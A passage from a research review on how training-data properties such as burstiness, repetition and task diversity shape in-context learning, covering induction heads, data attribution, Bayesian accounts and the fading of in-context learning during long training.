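If rarity promotes in-context learning by making memorising difficult, other obstacles to memorising should have the same effect. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, trained networks on 200, 400 and 600 Omniglot characters, too few for in-context learning to appear. When they gave the query's character a wrong label in 20% of sequences, even the networks trained on 200 characters learned in context. This fits the idea that memorising and in-context learning compete, but the label changes also rewarded in-context learning directly. In bursty sequences, they changed the label on every copy of the character, so the networks could get the right answer from the context but not from memory.

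Clustering may also help by bringing related items closer together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, take longer to emerge when contexts are longer. The paper suggests that clustering effectively shortens the context.

In-context learning may not last. Reddy's network always ended up relying on its weights if any of the sequences were non-bursty, because it could not solve those from context. Chan and colleagues saw some of their networks drift the same way. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) also studied heavy-tailed training distributions, in which unusual tasks are relatively frequent. These helped a model identify the right task when the test data differed from the training data, but they harmed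 generalisation, especially when data were scarce.

### Recurrent networks can do it, but rarely

Chan and colleagues tested two kinds of recurrent network, with 15 combinations of training settings for each kind and depth, and none learned in context. These networks were only loosely matched in size to the transformers. The 12-layer transformer had 831,479 weights, while the 12-layer LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer, had 627,959. The recurrent networks were no better than the transformers at memorising, so a stronger preference for memorising cannot be the whole reason they failed to learn in context.

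*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) found exceptions in a larger search, which covered thirteen architectures and 1,512 training runs on the Omniglot task. Without bursty sequences, no architecture learned in context, as expected, since the context almost never contained the answer. When half the sequences were bursty, Llama 2's transformer design showed a strong preference for in-context learning, but GPT-2's needed 90% to do so consistently. The three kinds of recurrent network failed on average, but the best run of each learned in context when 90% or 100% of sequences were bursty, and one kind also did so at 50%. Only one architecture, a simple convolutional network, never succeeded in any run.

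Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick attribute the recurrent networks' successes to lucky training settings. RetNet, another non-transformer design, succeeded in only 2 of 108 runs, and at that rate 15 runs would probably produce no successes. All thirteen architectures learned three other tasks that could be solved only from the context. Recurrent networks can therefore learn in context, but they nearly always memorise when that is also an option, and the data have to favour the context more heavily to prevent it.

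### Photographs, brain signals and video

An Omniglot character is a simple drawing with one label, and real data are messier. Bratulić and colleagues reproduced the effect of burstiness on Omniglot, but the same recipe produced no in-context learning on three collections of photographs. In-context learning appeared on all three once the bursty sequences contained exact copies of the query image instead of other images from its class. They argue that the network has to learn both how to attach each label to its image and how to find the image that resembles the query, and that neither skill is useful without the other. Exact copies make the second skill trivial, so the network can start learning the first.

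The small number of classes may explain part of the failure, however. Two of the collections, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, have only about a hundred classes each, and Bratulić and colleagues had found that burstiness alone was not enough even on Omniglot with 600 classes. They also conclude that burstiness is not essential, because a single exact copy in the context was enough. But one copy still makes the query's class far more likely to recur than a random draw would, so the result is stronger evidence that several repetitions are unnecessary than that clustering is unnecessary.

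Bratulić and colleagues found that repeating images helped in-context learning, while Chan and colleagues got the least in-context learning when every image of a character was identical. The two experiments differ in where the copies occur. With one image per character, the network sees the same image throughout training and can easily memorise it. Bratulić and colleagues repeated an image within a sequence but varied the images between sequences, which makes matching easy and keeps memorising hard.

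They also tested the network on three EEG datasets (recordings of electrical activity in the brain) that it had not trained on. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Burstiness alone gave 33% to 34%, adding swapped labels gave 35% to 39%, and adding exact copies as well gave 38% to 48%. Together, these ingredients also help with noisy signals, but on the hardest dataset the gain is under five percentage points.

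*Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested all three properties on first-person videos of everyday actions. The model saw 16 clips with short descriptions, then had to describe a new clip. In the bursty version, half the clips shared the new clip's verb and half shared its noun, but none shared both. For a clip of someone cutting a carrot, the context might show people cutting other things and doing other things with carrots. The resulting models described rare actions better when given more examples.

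When Yu and colleagues trained on randomly chosen clips instead, the first four examples at test time still improved the descriptions, but further examples did little or made them worse. Cutting the training data to the 100 most common actions clearly weakened in-context learning. Keeping the top 500 weakened it only slightly, and those models did better than the full-data models when given no examples, which looks like the trade-off again. Standardising the wording, so that each verb and noun had one form, had the smallest effect.

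The evidence on burstiness is the weakest of the three, because Yu and colleagues tested every model on bursty contexts. The models trained on random clips faced an unfamiliar arrangement, which could explain some of their difficulty. The skew experiment mostly changed the number of different actions, so it is closer to Chan and colleagues' test of the number of classes than to their test of the exponent. Each model also contained a language model that other developers had already trained on ordinary text, and its weights stayed fixed. Yu and colleagues may therefore have taught the system to apply an ability it already had to video.

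### Burstiness in real text

Zhao and colleagues came closer to the original question by training language models with 1.3 billion weights on 150 billion tokens of real text. Developers usually fill each training sequence with several unrelated documents. Zhao and colleagues compared this with sequences of documents from one source, such as Wikipedia, and with sequences of documents on similar subjects. In a fourth condition, the model could not attend from one document to another.

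They measured burstiness by fitting a Zipfian exponent to the token frequencies within each sequence. A lower value means more burstiness. (This is separate from the exponent for a whole corpus.) Accuracy is the average over seven text classification tasks with examples in the prompt:

| Training sequences | Exponent, 2,048 tokens | Accuracy | Exponent, 8,192 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
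| Unrelated documents | 2.122 | 63.5% | 1.976 | 62.4% |
| Same source | 2.119 | 65.0% | 1.951 | 66.0% |
| Similar subjects | 2.107 | 70.9% | 1.925 | 69.5% |
| No attention between documents | 2.119 | 70.5% | 1.952 | 71.2% |

The first three rows appear to support burstiness, but accuracy in the fourth is more than five points higher than for documents from one source, even though the exponents are practically the same. Zhao and colleagues conclude that grouping similar documents may help by removing distractions, and that burstiness merely accompanies the grouping. They may be right, but this comparison doesn't settle the question. The similar exponents suggest that they measured the whole sequence in both cases, whereas the model in the fourth row could only use the current document, which is probably burstier than the whole sequence.

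The exponents also differ very little, because every document in the experiment was ordinary text with its clusters intact. The results therefore cannot show how a model trained on text without clusters would turn out. Shuffling sentences between documents would break up the clusters, but it would also destroy the arguments, stories and explanations that run through a text. If the resulting model were worse, it would be hard to tell whether the missing clusters were the cause.

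Artificial text avoids this problem. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) builds burstiness and long-tailed token frequencies into a controlled task. It cites earlier work finding that, without such properties, in-context learning takes much more training or never appears. Burstiness may therefore be necessary in some settings and only speed up learning in others. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses text closer to natural language, generated from the statistics of real word pairs, and varies how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it.

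## Repeated patterns in text and the attention heads that copy them

Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so they are useful wherever text repeats itself. They let researchers trace the effect of repetition in the training text to a specific part of the network, and some researchers have argued that in-context learning as a whole depends on them.

### How a transformer copies from its context

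Suppose that a story mentions "Dr Vasquez" and that "Dr" comes up again a page later. If each word is one token, the network can predict "Vasquez" in three steps, which Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, set out for the general pattern A B … A:

1. At the first "Vasquez" (B), a previous-token head attends to the token just before it. The head adds a record to the list of numbers for "Vasquez" that the preceding token was "Dr" (A).
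2. At the second "Dr", an induction head in a later layer attends to tokens whose record matches the current token. "Vasquez" has such a record.
3. The induction head adds information from "Vasquez" to the list for the second "Dr", which raises the probability of "Vasquez" as the next token.

The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so a transformer normally needs at least two layers to copy in this way. The procedure does not depend on what A and B are, so it works on names that were never in the training data, and even on random tokens.

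To find these heads, researchers run the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself, such as 5 2 9 7 5 2 9 7. At the second 5, an induction head should attend to the first 2. The prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that a head gives to the right token, so a perfect head scores 1. The score measures only attention, and a head can attend to the right token without making the model more likely to predict it.

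Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, first reported that these heads form abruptly. As Şahin and colleagues recount, many heads reached high prefix-matching scores within a short span of training, just as the training loss dropped sharply and the models got better at using their context. This happened after one to three billion tokens in models of every size with at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is around the 500th token of a text than near its beginning. They proposed that a wide range of in-context abilities begins with the formation of induction heads.

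Later work found that the timing varies more than this, and that the training set-up largely predicts it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights:

tokens before the heads start to form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the training steps needed by about 23% but raises the tokens needed by about 55%. The number of weights made no significant difference.

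### How much repetition it takes

The same study describes the repetition in a text with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred earlier in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that the same token follows as before. In this sequence of ten tokens, four are repeats:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
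| Occurred earlier | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same next token as before | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | no | yes | no |

The frequency is therefore 4/10, or 0.4. B comes after A both times, and F comes after E both times. But C follows the first B while E follows the second, and nothing follows the second F because the sequence ends. Copying would work for two of the four repeats, so the reliability is 0.5.

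The researchers imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence of their generated text. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination. Heads formed only when frequency and reliability were both high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. For example, heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 but not with the two values swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. If the earlier continuation is usually wrong, copying it does little to improve a network's predictions, however often tokens recur.

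A fitted curve gives the reliability at which the best head's prefix-matching score reaches about 0.5:

reliability ≈ 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The required reliability rises from about 0.2 when half the tokens are repeats to about 0.9 when only one token in a hundred is.

Ordinary text gave similar results. Models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, and over 95% of these passages contain no repeated pair. When the researchers selected longer passages so that more of them contained repeated pairs, the heads strengthened faster and further, but they did not start to form significantly earlier.

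Experiments with nine artificial languages suggest that repetition alone may not be enough to produce these heads. In some of the languages, the next token depended on the current one only through the imposed repeats. No head in models trained on these languages learned to attend to the right token, even when the frequency and reliability of the repeats were both 0.9, although other measures showed some copying. Skewed word frequencies and word categories mattered only in borderline cases. When repeats had a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in models trained on the language that had a Zipfian distribution, word categories and dependence between neighbouring tokens.

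### Which documents speed up the heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the real documents that produce induction heads. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. They retrained each model with the original data order and seed, saving many checkpoints around the time the heads form. In each model they chose one strong induction head and computed influence scores for that head's weights alone. They measured influence on how much the head promotes the correct token in repeating random sequences, rather than on the loss on a test question. They scored every training sequence the model saw while the heads were forming, about 800,000 to 1.2 million per model.

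Influence scores are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining the models. In some runs they prevented the model from learning from the sequences with roughly the top tenth of scores, and in others they duplicated those sequences. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random sequences. Deleting the influential sequences delayed or weakened the heads, while deleting random ones had a negligible effect. Duplicating the influential sequences made the heads appear earlier than duplicating random ones did. They also duplicated sequences that matched the influential ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, unpredictability and subject area. These helped less, so the influence scores capture more than a count of repeated phrases.

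The most influential sequences were highly repetitive, and many were LaTeX (the markup mathematicians use to write papers), XML or program code. One was a file of colour settings in which the same tags surround long encoded strings. Another repeated the letters "Aczg" over and over. Someone cleaning a corpus would probably remove some of these sequences. In OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, the top sequences included looser patterns, such as lists of episode titles and tables of months with values. Chen and colleagues did not retrain these models to check the effect.

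The meaning of the text seems to contribute little. Chen and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 most influential sequences for the smallest model, and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the prefix-matching score at the end of the interval from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Text generated from patterns in the largest model's own influential sequences raised its score only to 0.521. When they inserted 100,000 sequences, natural ones worked better than generated ones, perhaps because 900 patterns do not offer enough variety.

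Deleting the influential sequences did not stop the heads from forming, and models trained with and without them eventually reached similar scores. The top tenth of sequences accounted for at most half of the total positive influence. The score still rose even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of sequences during the critical stretch. The influential sequences therefore affect how fast the heads form but are not strictly necessary. The experiments on frequency and reliability suggest that the heads do need some reliable repetition, but ordinary text contains it in so many places that no particular tenth of the corpus is indispensable.

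The influential sequences were also spread evenly through training, so a sudden supply of suitable text cannot explain why the heads appear abruptly. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from several hundred steps earlier or later, the replacements worked too. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect of repetitive text accumulates steadily until the heads form, and that highly repetitive documents make them form sooner.

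### Whether in-context learning consists of copying

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning with the loss-based score that Olsson and colleagues had used. The score improved when duplication strengthened the induction heads and worsened when deletion weakened them. They regard this as direct causal evidence that the heads underlie in-context learning, while allowing that something else might affect both. But they changed the data, and repetitive documents could teach a network things other than copying. Copying also improves the score directly. A model that can copy will predict late tokens better than early ones, because it has more earlier text to copy from, even if it can't learn a new task from examples.

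In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested performance on actual tasks. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, some on ordinary text alone and others with snippets inserted between passages. A snippet consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens in the original order, in reverse, or in either order at random. The chance of inserting a snippet before a passage started at 50% and fell steadily to zero over training. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps.

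At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the models trained with snippets, and slightly more heads showed signs of copying, but these models did not learn better from examples. At 0.5 billion weights, the best model with snippets scored 23.9% on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 23.6% for the model trained only on ordinary text. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list, the smaller models performed about equally well with and without snippets.

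The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have hidden a benefit from better copying. At 1 billion weights, the largest size, the model trained only on ordinary text did clearly better on the 19 tasks. But it had twelve heads with signs of copying, against six in the model trained with same-order snippets, and its induction heads appeared in earlier layers. Sabry and Belz conclude that snippets reliably increase copying activity, but their measurements at this size contradict that. The comparison is therefore not evidence that additional copying heads fail to help.

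Switching heads off in the trained models gives more direct evidence. Sabry and Belz removed the strongest induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks:

| Weights | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | Same-order snippets, induction heads removed | Same-order snippets, random heads removed |
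|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The induction heads clearly contribute to these tasks, although the smallest model's results are noisy, since removing random heads produced a 17% gain. Several of the tasks involve choosing something from the prompt, which copying should help with. Even so, the models trained on ordinary text kept more than three quarters of their accuracy without their strongest induction heads. The models trained with snippets depended on these heads less. Sabry and Belz suggest that several heads in these models had learned to copy and could stand in for one another. Heads trained partly on random tokens may instead have been less useful for these tasks.

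Şahin and colleagues did the opposite and reduced the incentive to copy. Their method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the loss if the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. When "Dr Vasquez" appears a second time, the model still reads "Vasquez" but is not trained to predict it there. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. They trained two models with 1 billion weights each on the same text, one with Hapax and one without.

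By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. A general loss of training signal does not explain this gap. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of tokens excluded at random, and it reached 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 0.8, compared with one in the Hapax model. Of the ten Hapax heads that attended best to the right token, six lowered its probability.

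Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the prompt normally doesn't contain the answer. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the answer is "Cairo". Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may occur in the examples by chance. They therefore repeated the test with examples that never had the same answer as the question. These are the average accuracies:

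| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

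The Hapax model's overall advantage when the examples exclude the correct answer is probably overstated. If a task has only two possible answers, every example then shows the wrong one, so copying from them lowers a model's score. Excluding the answer makes practically no difference in the linguistic and translation tasks, and the Hapax model did better than the ordinary model on both. Its performance with the answer excluded also began to rise at about the same time as the ordinary model's. Two runs with other seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

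Şahin and colleagues also found that the loss-based score jumped suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse over training in the Hapax model, even though the Hapax model could still do the abstractive tasks. When they calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The joint change that Chen and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that repetitive text affects copying, but weak evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

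Copying heads thus seem to account for only part of in-context learning, though Hapax did not eliminate copying completely and the remaining heads might still contribute. According to Sabry and Belz, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) found that switching off a few induction heads in trained models reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. But in similar experiments, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), whom Şahin and colleagues cite, found that function vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples demonstrate, mattered more than induction heads. They also found signs that some function vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. That would give copying an indirect role, but the Hapax model developed function vector heads without the usual burst of induction heads.

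Earlier work suggests that parallel structures, meaning phrases in the same context that follow the same template, might teach a model the tasks that copying cannot solve. An example is "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi" and "the capital of Ghana is Accra". Yanda Chen and colleagues removed such structures from pretraining data in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), which Şahin and colleagues cite as evidence that the structures support in-context learning. The results of Şahin and colleagues are compatible with this. In the second phrase, Hapax would exclude "of" from the loss because it completes the repeated pair "capital of", but it would keep "Accra", which the model can't copy. The first phrase still helps the model predict "Accra" by showing that the name of a city should come next. Excluding words like "Accra" from the loss as well would test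 whether parallel structures are what preserves in-context learning in Hapax models.

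## How many different tasks a network must see before it can solve new ones

Sentences about the capitals of different countries may teach a model a task that it cannot solve by copying. But a network trained on only a few tasks could learn each one separately and still fail on a new one. Researchers have therefore varied the number of tasks in the training data to find out when a network learns a procedure that also works on new tasks.

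Task diversity is the number of different tasks in the training data, or how widely those tasks are spread. It is separate from the amount of data. For example, 128 million training sequences could be split into two million for each of 64 tasks or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks. With a fixed total, adding tasks leaves fewer sequences for each one, so an experiment also needs to vary the total to separate the two effects. Some theoretical work cannot separate them. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which every training example has its own task, so the number of tasks always equals the number of examples.

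### The Bayesian account

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible explanation of what it observes, called the prior, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that language models do this with tasks:

1. Every training document has a hidden concept that governs its text. For example, a short Wikipedia biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The frequencies of the concepts in the training data form the prior.
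2. A model has to infer the concept from the text so far to predict the next token well. Xie and colleagues assume that the model has enough data and capacity to fit the training distribution exactly.
3. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and the model infers it in the same way. Each example makes the right concept more probable relative to the others.
4. The concept behind the prompt must be one of the training concepts.

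For a finite set of concepts, the model's prediction is then

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts.

When a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". Such a prompt is unlikely text, since biographies rarely jump from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still identifies the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the unusual format. They also trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents with hidden concepts. Both learned in context, although LSTMs failed to do so in Chan and colleagues' experiment with handwritten characters.

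The fourth step limits what a model can learn from a prompt. If a task has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples can raise that probability. The model would settle on whichever training task fits the examples best, even if none fits them well.

### Regression with a limited number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this limit with tasks they could count. A task is a list of eight numbers, w. The network receives up to 16 examples, each of which pairs a random input x (also eight numbers) with an output

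y = w·x + noise,

where w·x multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The network never receives w. It has to predict each y from the earlier pairs. Before training, the researchers drew M tasks at random from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of these. They then tested the network on fresh examples of the M tasks and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

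They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor knows the M training tasks and nothing else. It weights each one by how well it fits the examples so far:

estimate of w = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can do better on the training tasks. Ridge regression instead assumes only that w comes from the normal distribution, which makes it the best predictor for new tasks:

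estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

The memorising predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates even when w is a single number. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The squared error is 0.25 for w = 1 and 2.25 for w = −1, so their weights are exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. The memorising predictor gives w = 1 a probability of about 98%, and its estimate is 0.982 − 0.018 ≈ 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. The memorising predictor is much closer if the true w is 1, but ridge regression is closer if the true w is 0.5, a task that was not in the training data. Ten copies of the same example would move the ridge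 estimate to 0.49 and the memorising estimate to 1.

### The threshold

The larger of the two main networks in the study had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. When those sequences came from up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor, so it did well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. It did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but no longer reached the lowest possible loss on the training tasks.

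The change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by adding training sequences without adding tasks. The extra sequences made the network less like ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but more like it above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The threshold was the same whether the researchers added sequences by using larger batches or more training steps. Just above the threshold, the network did as well as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

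The network solved new tasks because it had not fully minimised its training loss. The simple Bayesian account predicts that it would fail on them, since the M tasks are the whole training distribution and a model that fitted this distribution exactly would be the memorising predictor. The account also predicts that more sequences per task should bring the network closer to that predictor, whatever the number of tasks.

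Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network was still memorising its many tasks but remembering them imprecisely, which would spread some probability to similar new tasks. They replaced each task in the memorising predictor with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this modified predictor.

The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on the data. For a smaller network with four layers, it was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised the threshold, while making the larger one wider had no effect. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. The threshold also rose with the number of dimensions, from about 2^14 tasks for 8 dimensions to 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. The number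 of tasks needed to cover the whole space densely grows much faster, exponentially with the dimension, so the network does not need a training task close to every new one.

### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, defend a different Bayesian account. They suggest that training updates probabilities for whole strategies, and that the network's output is an average of the memorising and generalising predictions, weighted by these probabilities. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

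η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants α and γ describe how fast evidence from the data accumulates. ΔC includes a third constant, β, which sets how strongly the network favours simple solutions. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and took the smallest file size. A memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its file grows with the number of tasks, whereas ridge regression needs the same short program for any number of tasks.

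Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the memorising predictor's better fit, and the network generalises. As N grows, the better fit counts for more and eventually outweighs the penalty. With many tasks, the penalty is so large that this may not happen before training ends. Experiments that stop at a fixed point therefore show a threshold number of tasks above which the network still generalises.

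Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and an urn problem, in which the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mixture of colours. They fitted the three constants to part of the results, and the formula also predicted the results for conditions they had left out. In regression it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. Larger networks had a smaller complexity penalty, which is consistent with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

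The formula has two weaknesses. Wurgaft and colleagues concede that the size of a compressed program is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement. They also chose settings in which two predictors explain nearly all of the behaviour, whereas a language model can use many more strategies.

One defence of the Bayesian view is that in-context learning is Bayesian under the right assumptions, because ridge regression is the best Bayesian predictor for the distribution that the training tasks came from. This seems fair, but it requires giving up the claim that a network can only solve tasks to which its training data gave some probability. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites other evidence against the Bayesian view, a finding that large language models violate the martingale property. This property requires that a learner's prediction not change on average if it first generates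 more examples from its own predictions.

### Why in-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues found that sequences with clustered characters strongly favoured in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with only clustered sequences in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and the networks increasingly relied on memorised labels. This was surprising because every training sequence had the answer in its context, so the networks never needed to memorise anything.

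Deeper networks did not keep the ability for longer. More classes raised the peak and slowed the decline. More images per class also raised the peak, at least up to 20, but made the decline steeper. With the total number of images held equal, 12,800 classes of 20 images gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 classes of 160. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had lowered the threshold in regression, and here it seemed to stop the fading altogether. If language models behave in the same way, developers who train small models for very long to make them cheaper to run could lose in-context abilities without seeing any sign of it in the loss. Singh and colleagues did not test full language models, but they found the same fading when they replaced the images with token representations from Llama models.

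The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues predicts when memorising should overtake generalising, which happens at η = 0:

N* = [ΔC / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make generalisation last four times as long. More tasks can also bring the two predictors closer together, which reduces ΔL. If the penalty doubled and ΔL halved, generalisation would last 16 times as long. In the experiments, the time grew faster than the number of tasks.

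Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing in the urn problem from the data alone, without fitting any constants. They describe the urns as topics, each with its own probabilities for the words in a vocabulary. The generalising predictor works from the counts in the current document:

probability of a word = (its count so far + 1) / (words so far + vocabulary size)

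With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that has occurred five times among the first 18 gets a probability of 6/50, or 12%. This rule is the same for every topic, so the amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on the number of topics. The memorising predictor needs the word probabilities of every training topic. For an ideal learner, its remaining excess loss per word is approximately

(topics × (vocabulary size − 1)) / (2 × training words)

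With 512 topics and 32 words, there are 15,872 probabilities to estimate. A corpus of 1,000 documents of 128 words each leaves an excess loss of about 0.06, and 10,000 such documents leave about 0.006. As predicted, trained transformers at first improved on both old and new topics, but later got worse on new ones. Adding topics delays only the memorising, so the network generalises for longer.

### Separate circuits for memorising and generalising

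In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the parts of two-layer transformers that carry out each strategy. Their tasks are Markov chains, sequences of items drawn from ten possibilities, in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities.

The generalising circuit uses an induction head to count which items followed the current item earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. The memorising circuit uses the whole sequence to form a representation of which chain it comes from, then uses this to retrieve that chain's stored probabilities in later layers. Identifying a known chain takes fewer items than estimating a new one, so memorising gives better predictions on the training chains.

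Gibson and colleagues found that the outcome depends on two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms before the generalising one, and the network never generalises well. The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, so above the lower threshold it forms first. Between the thresholds, the network later switches from generalising to memorising, but halving the distance to the upper threshold makes generalisation last about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, the network apparently cannot store the chains well enough to retrieve them, and generalisation should last indefinitely.

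It is still unclear whether training on enough tasks makes in-context learning permanent. When Raventós and colleagues trained their small network four times as long, its threshold did not change. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, at least in the urn problem. Cagnetta and Christensen's theory implies that a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data and training must end up memorising. These results are compatible if the upper threshold comes from the network's limited storage, as Gibson and colleagues propose, because the theory assumes no such limit. However, Gibson and colleagues inferred the threshold partly by extrapolating from how long generalisation lasted below it, and no experiment can run long enough to confirm that generalisation is permanent.

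### How widely the tasks must be spread

A network may learn less from a thousand nearly identical tasks than from a hundred very different ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the spread of regression tasks. Each task is a direction in ten-dimensional space, which corresponds to a point on the surface of a sphere. They drew training tasks only from a cap around one pole and tested the networks on the whole sphere. A cap with a half-angle of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, and one with a half-angle of 180 degrees covers all of it.

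Networks trained on tasks from caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, which is 60 degrees from the nearest training task when the cap is 120 degrees. With noise in the outputs, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap cannot give an estimate outside it, so the networks again did better than the simple account predicts.

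The missing region is smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the surface and a cap of 135 degrees covers over 99%. The networks generalised to distant tasks only after training on nearly the whole range.

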